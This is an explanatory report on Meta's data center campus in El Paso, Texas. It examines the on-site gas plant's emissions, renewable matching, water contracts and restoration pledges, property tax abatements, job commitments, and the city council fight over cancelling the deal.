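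Permit paperwork for the Meta site projects relatively low levels of these local pollutants, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* (2026), a reprint of an investigation by Mendoza-Moyers. By a rough calculation, McCloud would emit about 90 to 160 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. This assumes a tenth of a pound per megawatt-hour, a plausible rate for gas engines with good catalysts. The low end of the range assumes the plant serves a 220-megawatt load that averages 90% of its maximum, generating about 1.7 million megawatt-hours a year. The high end assumes it runs at full output all year, generating 3.2 million.

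That estimate depends on the catalysts, which clean the exhaust and wear out with use. An engine with a failed catalyst can emit many times as much, and McCloud will have 813 engines to maintain. How strictly the permit requires testing may therefore matter as much as its emission limits.

Even low emissions from one plant can do harm where the air is already bad. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, said that a small increase could have significant health effects on communities nearby and downwind. Two other large data centers with their own power plants are due in the region: Project Jupiter, which Oracle is building about 20 miles away in New Mexico, and a campus planned at Fort Bliss, an Army post in El Paso. Regulators have largely assessed the three separately, partly because they lie in two states. The community of Chaparral, New Mexico,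 is just across the state line from Meta's site. New Mexico can regulate air quality within its borders but has no authority over a plant a few hundred yards away in Texas.

The three projects together will emit as much greenhouse gas as more than two million cars, according to the investigation. McCloud's share is probably modest. Small gas engines emit about half a metric ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the plant would release between 0.9 million and 1.6 million tons a year at the two levels of output used above. At 4.6 tons per car, that equals the emissions of 190,000 to 350,000 cars. These figures exclude unburned methane that escapes, which would add to the warming.

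Even a modest share is a problem for local climate targets. Under its climate plan, El Paso aims to halve the city's emissions by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. Chris Canales, a city councilman, said the plan did not account for the gas plant and that the plant would run contrary to the city's goals. El Paso Electric aims for 80% carbon-free electricity by 2035. In 2024 the share was 41.7%, most of it nuclear. If the utility's other customers average 1,200 megawatts, as assumed earlier, adding 1.7 million megawatt-hours of gas power to the 2024 mix would reduce the carbon-free share to about 36%. The new solar farms would reverse part of that drop. The utility did not explain to Inside Climate News how it would meet its target while adding gas.

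### Solar promises and renewable matching

Many people in El Paso expected the data center to run on solar power. Tomblin told the El Paso Times in 2024 that Meta required solar or other renewable energy for the site. James Schichtl, an El Paso Electric vice president, testified to the commission the next year that the utility assumed serving the data center would require two large solar farms. Canales recalled that Meta's public commitments included solar panels on the site itself.

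Meta's December 2023 contract with the city was much weaker. Under it, Meta was exploring solar and other alternatives but "shall not be obligated to pursue" them. Verónica Carbajal, an organizer with the Sembrando Esperanza Coalition, a local environmental justice group, said residents had heard that Meta was "going green" and learned otherwise when they read the contracts. The coalition, which wants the city to end those contracts, had repeatedly asked for assurances that data centers would not raise electric bills.

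By January 2026 Tomblin was making a different argument. She told an industry conference that a data center needs power around the clock, which is hard to supply with only renewables and storage. That was equally true in 2024, but the size and speed of the project had since changed. When Schichtl spoke of two solar farms, the utility was planning for a much smaller load, and its grid could have supplied power at night.

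Meta now says it will pay for new renewable generation elsewhere to match all the electricity the data center uses. Reyes, the utility's spokesman, cited this commitment in defense of the gas plant and said Meta had requested gas as the fastest option. Neither company explained to Inside Climate News how the matching would work, and neither answered Argus Media's request for comment.

Matching usually means supporting enough renewable generation to equal a company's electricity use over a year, though the generation can be in another place and at other hours. A one-gigawatt campus averaging 90% of its maximum would use about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. Matching that with solar alone would take around 3,000 megawatts of panels. Copperhead and Black Mountain, the two solar farms for which El Paso Electric sought approval in April, total 300 megawatts, and the utility intends them for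 all its Texas customers. With their batteries, they would cost $872 million before tax credits.

The solar farms Meta pays for could offset much of McCloud's carbon dioxide if nobody would otherwise have built them and they displace coal or gas power. They would offset less if they were likely to be built anyway, or if they mostly produced power at midday on a grid that already had plenty. Meta can keep its promise of 100% matching without running the campus itself on solar power, which may disappoint people who expected it to.

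Matching also does not reduce nitrogen oxide pollution in El Paso. During the bridge period, the McCloud plant and the part of the campus it serves have no connection to the grid, so outside solar farms cannot reduce the hours that the plant's engines run.

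## Water for the campus

Nearly all the electricity the campus uses will turn into heat, and Meta will need water in summer to remove some of that heat. Meta's contract with El Paso Water, the city's utility, allows up to 2.5 million gallons a day. The utility expects average use of about 480,000 gallons a day, according to its *Meta Water Service Questions and Answers*. Critics tend to cite the contract maximum, while officials tend to cite the expected average.

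### How the cooling uses water

In its June letter to the city council, Meta described a closed-loop liquid cooling system. Liquid absorbs heat from the servers, carries it to equipment that releases it outdoors, and flows back to the servers, so the loop itself loses almost no water.

Water is lost where the heat leaves the building. In cool weather, fans can remove the heat by blowing air over the outdoor equipment. On a hot afternoon the air is too warm, so operators usually evaporate water to cool it. Meta's letter does not describe the outdoor equipment, but this arrangement would fit its statement that the campus will use no water for most of the year.

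Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A campus running at a full gigawatt would have to evaporate more than nine million gallons a day to remove all its heat. The contract's 2.5 million gallons could remove about a quarter of that heat, so even on the hottest days most of it has to be removed without evaporating water.

The campus's water use will also vary widely by season around the 480,000-gallon average. If it needs no cooling water on at least half the days of the year, it must average at least about 960,000 gallons on the others. Those will mostly be summer days, when the rest of El Paso also uses the most water.

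The contract limits *withdrawal*, which is all the water a customer takes, while Meta's promise to restore water applies to *consumption*, the part that does not come back. Evaporated water counts as consumed. Its salts stay in the remaining water, so operators regularly drain some of that water into the sewer, where the utility can treat and reuse it.

### The contract with El Paso Water

The agreement dates from December 2023, when Meta was planning an $800 million project. The City of El Paso lists three tiers:

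| Tier | Average gallons per day | Maximum gallons per day |
|---|---|---|
| I | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| II | 750,000 | 1 million |
| III | 1.5 million | 2.5 million |

*El Paso, the Sun City*, a local campaigner's briefing from Celaya Solutions, says the campus could need up to 1.5 million gallons of water a day at full size. That figure is the permitted daily average in the last tier, not the single-day maximum, and it applies to the one-gigawatt design. El Paso Water's *EPWater Discusses Water Service to Meta* says the limits stay the same however many phases Meta adds. VirtualBX reports that Meta has said the full buildout will stay within its existing water and wastewater agreements.

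The 480,000-gallon estimate comes from an independent consultant who assessed Meta's planned operations and the local climate. It is less than a third of the permitted average, so Meta could use much more if its plans change.

El Paso Water relies on the size of the meter and pipes to keep Meta from taking more than 2.5 million gallons in a day. That is a strong safeguard against a sudden surge, but it would not stop the campus from averaging more than 1.5 million gallons a day over a year. The utility would have to enforce that limit through the contract.

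Meta will pay the same rates as other customers in the "very large water user" class. El Paso Water's *Annual Comprehensive Financial Report* (2026) lists non-residential prices of $3.50 to $11.82 per 748 gallons for the year to February 2026. If those prices apply to Meta, its expected use would cost between $0.8 million and $2.8 million a year, before fixed charges and wastewater. The bill would probably be near the top of that range, because the highest price applies to water above 2.5 times a customer's average winter use, and Meta will use very little in winter. Even that would be tiny compared with an estimated rent of at least $1.5 billion, so the limits on volume matter more than the price.

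In a drought, Meta has to follow the same restrictions and emergency measures as everyone else. El Paso Water's description of the contract does not mention giving households priority over the data center if water runs short. The utility says the law requires it to treat similar customers alike and to serve any customer in its area if it has the capacity. A city ordinance also requires Meta to submit a water conservation plan, but the utility had not received one as of July 2026.

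### How much of the city's water is that?

El Paso Water pumped 39.8 billion gallons in 2025, and the city puts average household use at 202 gallons a day.

| Campus use | Gallons per day | Millions of gallons per year | Share of 2025 supply | Equivalent households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected average | 480,000 | 175 | 0.4% | 2,400 |
| Permitted average | 1.5 million | 548 | 1.4% | 7,400 |
| Daily maximum, all year | 2.5 million | 913 | 2.3% | 12,400 |

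Meta will almost certainly never use the maximum amount of water shown in the last row. John Balliew, the utility's chief executive, told the city council in July that Meta would reach it only at 117 degrees Fahrenheit, a temperature El Paso has never recorded (Gallegos, 2026, *El Paso Water reassures public on Meta data center's water usage*). The number of warm days, rather than the temperature on the hottest one, will determine the campus's annual water use.

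Summer peaks are a better test of the pipes and pumps. The utility's busiest day of 2025 was 18 June, when customers used 154.8 million gallons. Meta's maximum would have added 1.6% to that day's total.

El Paso Water expects Meta to rank about 11th among its largest customers. The 11 customers already in the utility's very large class averaged about 220,000 gallons a day each in the year to February 2026, and Meta would use more than twice that average. The ranking must therefore include customers outside that class, such as wholesale buyers.

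In 2025, El Paso's water utility pumped 7.2 billion gallons that it did not bill for because of leaks, faulty meters and other causes. That is about 41 times the expected use of Meta's campus. The unbilled amount grew by 1.9 billion gallons that year.

### Aquifers, a shrinking river and recycled water

The utility draws on two aquifers, the Hueco Bolson and the Mesilla Bolson, as well as the Rio Grande and reclaimed wastewater. It also removes salt from brackish groundwater at its Kay Bailey Hutchison plant. The Rio Grande supplies roughly half of the city's needs when it has water, according to *El Paso's Brief on Joint Motion to Enter Consent Decree* (2023), which the city filed in a court dispute over the river. The brief calls the groundwater "non-renewable".

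The Rio Grande has been unreliable. In May 2026, the National Weather Service (2026) reported that Elephant Butte, the main reservoir upstream, held 12.4% of its capacity and that the river was dry below Caballo Dam. El Paso Water's *Minutes* (2026) for July record a forecast that storage would fall to 1.5% of capacity by the end of the irrigation season, which would leave the city with little river water in 2027. The utility's board responded by letting managers buy new wells and pumps without competitive bidding. El Paso Water's *2025 Drought Resolution* (2025) contains the same 1.5% forecast for the previous season, so the board faces a lasting shortage.

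Meta's 0.4% share is small, but the drought makes that figure a little misleading. The utility cannot get more river water for a new customer in a dry year, so it would have to supply the campus mostly by pumping more groundwater, the source the city most wants to conserve. Meta will also need most of its water in summer, when the utility already expects to pump more to meet peak demand.

New supplies should more than cover the campus's demand. El Paso Water is building the Pure Water Center, which should be finished in 2029 and will turn treated wastewater into as much as 10 million gallons of drinking water a day, about 20 times Meta's expected average use. The utility also plans to buy about three million gallons a day (1.1 billion a year) that a contractor will recover from the desalination plant's salty waste. If either project is late, the utility will depend more heavily on wells during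 the campus's first summers of operation.

### Residents' objections and the utility's replies

Balliew considers the campus a normal customer. In its 2006 master plan for the Northeast, the utility expected housing or a mix of housing and business, not large data centers. The two versions of the plan allowed for 2.3 million and 3.7 million gallons a day. Meta's maximum is slightly above the first and well below the second, and its expected average is far below both. If the site were a golf course using the same amount, Balliew told the council, "nobody would be complaining about it". Meta expects to consume less water in a typical year than two golf courses in the Southwest. Asked whether El Paso has enough water for the next 50 years, Balliew answered "absolutely", according to Water News Network's *‘Absolutely’: El Paso Water CEO Says City Has Enough Water*.

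Josh Acevedo, a city council member, was not reassured. He said that current demand may not account for major changes in the climate, and that Meta can change the size of its project with almost no oversight by the city. The water contract partly addresses his second objection, since its limits have not increased as the campus has grown from $800 million to $14 billion. But the original limits were high enough that Meta could triple its expected water use without asking for approval.

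In May, US Representative Veronica Escobar (2026) asked the utility's board to consider stronger safeguards for data centers in general. She proposed contracts that require closed-loop cooling, real-time reports of water use, priority for residents in a drought, and separate rates. The cooling requirement would change little at Meta's site, where the system is already closed-loop and can still use 2.5 million gallons in a day. Drought priority would give households protection they do not have now, but the utility might have to show that data centers differ enough from other customers to justify it.

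Real-time reporting would need Meta's cooperation, because Texas law forbids water utilities to disclose an individual customer's use. Meta says it publishes water withdrawals for each facility once a year and will do so for El Paso when the campus is running, according to KWBU (2026). Residents could use a yearly total to check the 480,000-gallon estimate, but not to find out how much water the campus took in a particular month, such as a dry July.

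Residents also ask whether they are paying for Meta's pipes. The utility replies that it built much of the Northeast's water system more than a decade ago for expected growth, and paid for it partly with fees from developers. It says the money came "not solely" from existing customers, so they paid for some of it. But without Meta, they would have been paying for tanks and pipelines that stood partly unused.

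### Meta's promise to restore twice what it consumes

Meta has promised to restore 200% of the water the campus consumes to local watersheds. Its June letter lists four projects, which together should restore about 178 million gallons a year:

| Project | Where | Millions of gallons per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that tell farmers when to irrigate, with the company Arable | Up to 2,346 acres of cotton, alfalfa and corn in the El Paso region | 105.1 |
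| Micro-irrigation in place of flooding, with the company N-Drip | About 160 acres of pecans in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and El Paso County | 71.4 |
| First running water for 28 homesites, with the nonprofit DigDeep | Tierra de Oro, El Paso County | 0.97 |
| Running water for other communities near the border, with DigDeep | Lower Valley Water District | 0.43 |

If the campus consumes all of the 175 million gallons it is expected to withdraw, Meta will need to restore 350 million, about twice what these projects provide. If a fifth of the water goes to the sewer, Meta will need to restore 280 million. Meta describes these four projects as ones it is "already funding", and it has until the campus opens to find more.

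The four totals also measure different things. The pecan project is supposed to reduce consumption, which saves water for the region, while the sensor project reduces withdrawals. When farmers flood a field, some of the water soaks past the roots and returns to the aquifer or the river, so cutting withdrawals by 105 million gallons may save the region much less. If only the pecan project's savings counted, Meta would be restoring about 40% of the campus's expected withdrawals.

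Supplying running water to homes benefits residents but does not add water to the watershed. The Tierra de Oro figure equals about 95 gallons a day per homesite, which appears to be the amount the homes will use. Meta can count this water as restored because its definition of restoration includes providing safe drinking water. The two household projects make up less than 1% of the total.

The farm projects' effect on the aquifers that supply the campus depends on where each farm gets its water. The campus is above the Hueco Bolson, east of the Franklin Mountains, while the pecan orchards in Doña Ana County's river valley are above the Mesilla Bolson, to the west. El Paso Water pumps from both, so saving water in the Mesilla could help the city, but it would not refill the Hueco. A farmer who uses less river water may just leave more for other farms. The timing of the savings is more favorable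 than their location, because crops and the campus both need the most water in summer.

El Paso Water is a partner in the Tierra de Oro project, but the utility says that Meta chooses, funds and manages its own restoration projects and that they are separate from the water contract. The utility therefore cannot use that contract to make Meta keep its promise. Meta estimates that the projects' benefits will last only 10 years, but it could stay in El Paso for twice that long.

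### Other data centers nearby

Celaya Solutions' *Data Centers, Water, and Power* (2026), a one-page explainer, estimates that data centers could need 1.56 million gallons a day, against the city's 8.7 million gallons of spare supply. The total appears to combine Meta's permitted average of 1.5 million gallons with a peak of 60,000 at Project Jupiter, the Oracle campus in New Mexico. On those figures, the two would use 18% of the spare supply. At its expected average, Meta alone would use less than 6%.

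Project Jupiter does not belong in this calculation because it does not plan to cool its servers with El Paso's water. Oracle's *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026) describes a well whose water is unfit for drinking. According to Oracle's *Project Jupiter's water use* (2026), each of the four data center buildings needs about 2.5 million gallons once, to fill its cooling system, and the fuel cells that power the site need another 960,000. The total, about 11 million gallons, equals 23 days of Meta's expected use. Oracle says cooling will need at most 1,000 gallons a year after that.

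Oracle's plan for Project Jupiter suggests that Meta could cool its own campus with much less water. Refrigeration can replace evaporation on hot days, but it takes more electricity, which is also scarce in El Paso. Opponents of Project Jupiter dispute its figures, and Celaya Solutions' *Project Jupiter and the El Paso Data-Center Cluster* cites litigation alleging that the claimed average of 20,000 gallons a day is unsupported by technical data.

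Wiwynn, a server maker, is planning a site of about 150 megawatts in Socorro, southeast of El Paso. Celaya Solutions lists the site's water use as not yet public, but at Meta's expected rate per megawatt, it would use about 72,000 gallons a day. Adding Meta's expected use and the average that Project Jupiter claims brings the total to about 570,000 gallons a day, equal to roughly half a percent of El Paso Water's supply.

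The largest gap in the estimate is the campus planned at Fort Bliss, which Celaya Solutions' briefing leaves out. Each gigawatt there would add 480,000 gallons a day if its developers use Meta's cooling method, and almost nothing if they use Oracle's. According to the briefing, no public study totals the water use of the region's projects. The likely total is small enough for El Paso Water to supply, but a joint study would still be useful because the aquifers cross the state line and neither state regulates pumping in the other.

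Oracle expects its own conservation project to save 21 million gallons of water a year through Arable, the company behind Meta's largest restoration project, according to *New initiative will save more water than Project Jupiter data center uses* (Lopez, 2026). Oracle's and Meta's savings can be added together only if the two companies pay for sensors on different fields.

These figures mostly leave out construction, which needs water for concrete and dust control. Meta uses treated wastewater for some of this work. In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) went to court in August over a decision to let Santa Teresa Capital use irrigation water for industrial construction. The group says state officials gave away tens of millions of gallons without the public notice and hearing that the law requires.

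## Tax agreements, jobs and local opposition

On 5 December 2023 the El Paso City Council approved two tax contracts with Wurldwide, Meta's subsidiary, alongside the $8.5 million sale of the site. El Paso County had taken up a similar tax deal the day before. Good Jobs First, which tracks public subsidies to companies, says both deals last 35 years and cut property taxes by 80%.

The city also agreed to spend $12.5 million on roads near the site, more than it received for the land. Mendoza-Moyers reports that the money comes from a fund El Paso Electric pays into under the terms of its 2020 sale. Up to $7.5 million of it appears to be for Stan Roberts Sr. Avenue, which Meta must widen to four lanes by December 2028. The city repays Meta half the cost, up to that limit.

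### What the contracts give and require

The City of El Paso's *Tax Abatement Agreement* removes 80% of the city property tax on new buildings and equipment for 10 years, the longest period Texas law allows. Under the city's *380 Economic Development Program Agreement*, the owner then pays the full tax for 15 years and the city pays back 80% of it. The city also waives most permit, inspection and development fees.

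Each construction phase gets 25 years of tax reductions, but the contracts expire after 35 years, so a phase that Meta finishes and reports after 2032 would lose some of its 25 years. Press accounts describe the tax cut as lasting 15, 25 or 35 years.

In return, Meta has to invest $800 million and provide 50 full-time jobs. These are conditions for the tax cut, not duties, because the contracts allow Meta to build nothing at all. The penalties are:

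| What Meta fails to do | What the city can do |
|---|---|
| Open a building and invest $800 million within seven years of laying the first footings | End the contracts and collect the tax it had abated |
| Keep 50 jobs, but has 41 to 49 | Lower the 80% cut by 8 percentage points for each missing job that year |
| Keep at least 41 jobs | Cancel that year's cut |
| Finish the road on time | Remove one year of payments for the first phase for each year of delay |

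Meta has until about 2037 to create the 50 required jobs. It had laid foundations by May 2026, so its investment deadline falls in about 2033, and the jobs are due four years later. Meta could receive reduced taxes for most of a decade before the city could penalize it for having too few workers.

### Did anyone expect a $14 billion campus?

The contracts cover up to five phases, with a minimum of $800 million for each and no maximum. Meta sets the boundaries of each phase. A phase can consist entirely of equipment, and servers get the same 80% tax cut as buildings.

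Officials' estimates of the cost of the tax reductions were not based on the present campus. When the council voted, Meta was planning phases of about 800,000 square feet each, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta behind 1000 acre campus proposal in El Paso, Texas*. The City of El Paso values the city and county reductions at about $110 million for the first phase and up to $550 million for all five. The second figure is five times the first, so it appears to assume five phases of the minimum size, or a $4 billion campus.

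If the tax reductions grow in proportion to the investment, a $14 billion campus would receive about $1.9 billion over 25 years, not counting the servers. That is three and a half times the official maximum.

### An example with $1 billion of investment

Suppose Meta finishes $1 billion of buildings and equipment, and the county's appraisers value them at what they cost. Assume yearly tax rates of 0.8% for the city, 0.4% for the county, and 1.4% for the school district, community college and public hospital together. These are round numbers chosen for the example, but the city and county rates fit the official estimate, in which the city gives up about twice as much as the county. The yearly result, in millions of dollars, is:

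| | Full tax | Given up | Still collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| County | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Schools, college and hospital | 14.0 | 0 | 14.0 |
| Total | 26.0 | 9.6 | 16.4 |

Local governments together would collect 63% of the full tax, mostly because the schools, college and hospital give no discount. The city would collect only 20%. The school district may also gain less than the table shows, because Texas generally reduces state aid to a district when its tax base grows.

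If the property kept its value, the tax reductions would total $240 million over 25 years and the taxes collected would total $410 million, but the property will lose value. Good Jobs First estimates the city's share of the first-phase reductions at $73 million. At a 0.8% tax rate, that implies that $800 million of property will have an average taxable value of a little under 60% of its cost. The value would rise again each time Meta replaced old servers with new ones.

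The city's estimate of what it will collect is hard to reconcile with the $73 million figure. If $73 million is 80% of the tax on a phase, the remaining 20% is about $18 million, but the city's website lists "net collections" of $83.4 million per phase. The city must be counting other revenue, such as sales tax on construction materials, or assuming a larger investment. Five phases at $83.4 million come to $417 million, which is consistent with the city's April projection of more than $400 million in tax revenue over 25 years (City of El Paso, 2026).

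### What changed when Meta sold 80% of the campus

The sale to Project Sopaipilla Holdings did not need the city's approval. Both city contracts allow Wurldwide to sell the land and keep the tax benefits as long as it, or another Meta company that takes over the contracts, remains a tenant. Wurldwide can also transfer the contracts to the new owner by giving the city written notice, which would end its responsibility for the duties it transferred. Meta and BlackRock did not announce in July which option they had chosen. The county's contract may have different rules.

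In its letter to the council on 9 June, Meta described its commitments to El Paso at length but did not mention a new owner, although it had probably decided by March to bring in a partner.

The venture now owns the buildings and owes the tax on them, while Meta owes the tax on any servers it owns. If the leases are triple-net, Meta also covers the venture's tax bill and gets nearly all of the savings from the city and county tax reductions. At the rates in the example, those reductions on $14 billion of property would save about $134 million in the first full year, or roughly 8% of the estimated rent.

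BlackRock's funds benefit less directly. If Meta left in 2032, the venture could offer the next tenant two decades of reduced taxes, which would make the campus easier to rent or sell. This would also help Meta, which would owe less under its guarantee if the campus were worth more. An empty campus would keep its tax cut until the job requirement took effect in about 2037.

A default on the bond would probably leave the tax benefits in place. The city can end the contracts if a lender forecloses on the land, but in a default Sopaipilla Investor's bondholders would take over a stake in the venture, and the land would keep the same owner.

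### Jobs

Meta has promised 300 permanent jobs and more than 4,000 construction jobs at the peak, with over 2,300 people on site by July. It told the council in a letter that its investment and jobs were "formalized through binding agreements", but the city contracts mention only $800 million and 50 jobs. The city cannot enforce Meta's pledges of $10 billion in investment and 300 permanent jobs.

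The 50 jobs have to pay at least the median wage in the El Paso area, with a floor of $16.43 an hour, or about $34,000 a year. The contracts do not require Meta to fill them with local residents. Meta also has full discretion over how much of its construction budget goes to El Paso companies.

The $14 billion development cost works out to about $47 million for each of the 300 permanent jobs. This ratio reflects how little labor a data center needs once it is running, but it is a poor measure of the local benefit because it leaves out construction work, suppliers and taxes. If construction averages 2,500 workers for three years, it will provide 7,500 years of work, more than the 6,000 that 300 permanent employees would provide in 20 years. Meta reports working with more than 130 local companies. One supplier, Faith Technologies, is investing about $80 million in El Paso and expects to support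 over 200 jobs there, some of them serving other customers.

Investors are paying the $14 billion, so the ratio also doesn't measure public cost. Dividing the estimated $1.9 billion in tax reductions by 300 jobs gives about $6.4 million per job, or $257,000 a year for 25 years. The city's estimate for the first phase comes to $2.2 million for each of the 50 required jobs. By comparison, Mendoza-Moyers reports that in 2025 the council offered Ferveret, a startup that makes cooling technology for data centers, $875,000 to hire 30 people, or about $29,000 per job.

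El Paso's job requirement is small but not unusual. *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers* (Cobler and Keemahill, 2026) examined 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centers. Roughly half of the agreements had no job requirement, and together the 53 guaranteed 465 jobs.

### Training programs and the school grant

El Paso is one of the sites for America's Workforce Academy, which offers free training in skilled trades. Graduates are guaranteed a job with a Meta contractor at one of the company's data centers, though not necessarily the one in El Paso. Meta also gave $500,000 to El Paso's public schools for career programs in science, technology and the trades. In the example above, the city gives up about the same amount in tax each month on $1 billion of property.

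Meta's letter lists two smaller programs it planned to bring to the city: digital training for small businesses and mobile workshops that introduce students to the trades. BlackRock's charitable foundation is paying nearly $30 million for a program that should train more than 12,000 electricians over three years, according to the July announcement by Meta and BlackRock. That is about $2,500 per trainee, and the program is not specific to El Paso.

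### The case for the deal

City officials point out that the land produced no property tax while the city owned it. They expect the campus to bring other taxing bodies more than $1 billion over 25 years, in addition to the city's $400 million. Jon Barela heads the Borderplex Alliance, a regional business group that helped bring Meta to El Paso. He told Mendoza-Moyers that residents had been "clamoring" to shift taxes from homeowners to businesses.

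That shift is modest for a household. The city puts its collections from one phase at about $14 or $15 per household per year, so five such phases would be worth a little over $70.

Barela and others also cite Los Lunas, New Mexico, where Meta began building a data center in 2015. New Mexico state officials reported that the town's population grew by 20% in a decade, compared with 1% statewide, and credited Meta. But Los Lunas is within commuting distance of Albuquerque, so cheaper housing could explain much of the growth. The suppliers that have come to El Paso are better evidence of a wider benefit.

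These benefits count in the deal's favor only if Meta would not have come without the tax cut. The city said in the 380 agreement that it believed Meta would not have. But when Mendoza-Moyers asked why Meta chose El Paso, Meta's development director, Brad Davis, cited the site, its access to infrastructure and energy, and the local workforce. A discount worth about 8% of the rent could decide a choice between two similar cities, but it probably would not outweigh getting power a year later. The city may therefore have given up more than it needed to, though it could not have known that in 2023, when it was competing for a much smaller project that needed much less power.

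### How the opposition grew

Early in 2026, the Sembrando Esperanza Coalition, which feared higher electric bills, called for the city, the county and the utilities to end their contracts with Meta. Carbajal, its organizer, also objected to the secrecy around the gas plant. In a handout, the coalition described the tax deal as residents "subsidizing one of the richest companies in the world", Inside Climate News reported. Chris Canales, one of two current members who were on the city council when it approved the deal, doubted that a majority would want to cancel it, given the tax revenue at stake.

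The county hesitated first. In February, it postponed an amendment to its own agreement with Wurldwide while staff gathered more information, according to Hoodline's *El Paso County Slams Brakes on Meta's Massive Data Hub Deal* (2026). In March, residents asked the county commissioners to drop the amendment, according to Citizen Portal's automated summary of the meeting, *Residents urge county to void Chapter 381 amendment*.

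By late May the campaign was filling city council meetings. KVIA's *El Paso City Council considers policy to stop recruiting hyperscale data centers* (2026) describes dozens of speakers, many of whom wanted the council to cancel Meta's agreement and stop seeking new projects. KWBU reported that the council voted to end incentives but did not change Meta's existing contracts. A coalition volunteer told the station he had collected more than 1,500 signatures on several petitions, a small number in a city of 700,000.

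Council members Josh Acevedo and Lily Limón then proposed directing city staff to negotiate an end to the 380 agreement. For the hearing on 9 June, 183 people signed up to speak, enough to fill more than nine hours at three minutes each, according to KVIA's *El Paso residents, organizations seek to end Meta data center contract* (2026). Only 10 spoke in favor of keeping the deal, many of them union workers with access to jobs at the site, Bob Moore of El Paso Matters said in KRWG's *El Paso residents angry over data center deal and more* (2026). The imbalance was extreme, but it is not a reliable measure of public opinion because opponents of a project have more reason to attend a hearing.

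The council voted 5–3 to keep the agreement after seven hours, according to Que Onda Magazine's *El Paso City Council Keeps Meta Data Center Deal After Heated Debate*. Canales joined Acevedo and Limón in the minority. Barela later complained of "intimidation, threats, bullying" at a council meeting. KISS El Paso, a local radio station, criticized the remark as dismissive of residents.

### Why the city cannot easily cancel

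Meta can end either city contract at any time and for any reason. The city can do so only if Meta breaches the contract or fails to meet certain conditions, and usually only after giving the company time to fix the problem.

In April the city warned that ending the agreements without cause could cost it more than $1 billion. At the June hearing, its outside law firm, Husch Blackwell, explained the legal risks (Polk, 2026, *Potential legal impacts from breaking data center agreement*). KYYW, a radio station whose commentary opposed the deal, reported that the firm put the potential cost at up to $800 million.

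The city's April statement did not explain its figure, which may be the value of the tax cut itself. Scaled up to the $10 billion campus that Meta had announced by then, the city's tax reductions would be worth about $900 million over 25 years. If the figure is the tax cut, losing a lawsuit would cost the city roughly what the contracts already commit it to give up, plus legal fees. The damages could be much larger if Meta abandoned the campus and sued for what it had spent, but city officials saw little reason to expect Meta to leave.

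The contracts would give Meta a strong position in court. The loser would pay the other side's legal fees, a cost Mayor Renard Johnson stressed in KVIA's *City of El Paso says it can’t ‘simply cancel’ agreement with Meta* (2026). Limón's office raised the question of governmental immunity, which often protects cities from lawsuits, but the city waived its immunity as far as necessary for a court to order it to honor the contracts. It is less clear whether the waiver also covers large money damages. Each side gave up claims for indirect losses except in cases such as bad faith, which might include a deliberate cancellation.

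Johnson also worried that other companies would stop trusting the city's agreements. Opponents have a stronger reason to hesitate because ending the tax contracts might not stop the campus. The owners would pay more tax but could keep building, since the zoning allows a data center, the city no longer owns the land, and construction is under way.

### What the campaign achieved

Opponents have affected future projects more than Meta's. On 23 June the council was due to vote on whether to start negotiating a community benefits agreement with Meta, a contract that could cover hiring and environmental protection (Griego, 2026, *City Council to vote to begin negotiating Community Benefits Agreement*). Meta is not required to sign one, and the city has little to offer in exchange because it granted the tax cuts in 2023.

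In July the council approved its first policy framework for large data centers. *El Paso City Council approves data center policy framework* (Gallegos, 2026) describes it as a way to regulate future projects. The 380 agreement shields Meta from most rules the city might add later. New limits on construction apply to the campus only if they are necessary for public health and safety and cover the whole city, and the city may not write rules aimed at data centers. The city has had more success in the power plant case, where a state commission made the decision and Meta's tax contracts did not restrict what the city could ask for.

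State Representative Vince Perez filed 15 bills in November for the next legislative session, according to *State Rep. Perez targets Meta's El Paso tax deal* (Lopez, 2026). Perez said five of them would end the structure behind Meta's agreement. Meta may keep its benefits even if those five pass, because the city has agreed that if a new law interferes with the tax cuts, it will negotiate for at least 30 days over a replacement that preserves the original intent as far as possible. The council would have to approve any replacement, which would give it the bargaining power over Meta that it lacked in June.
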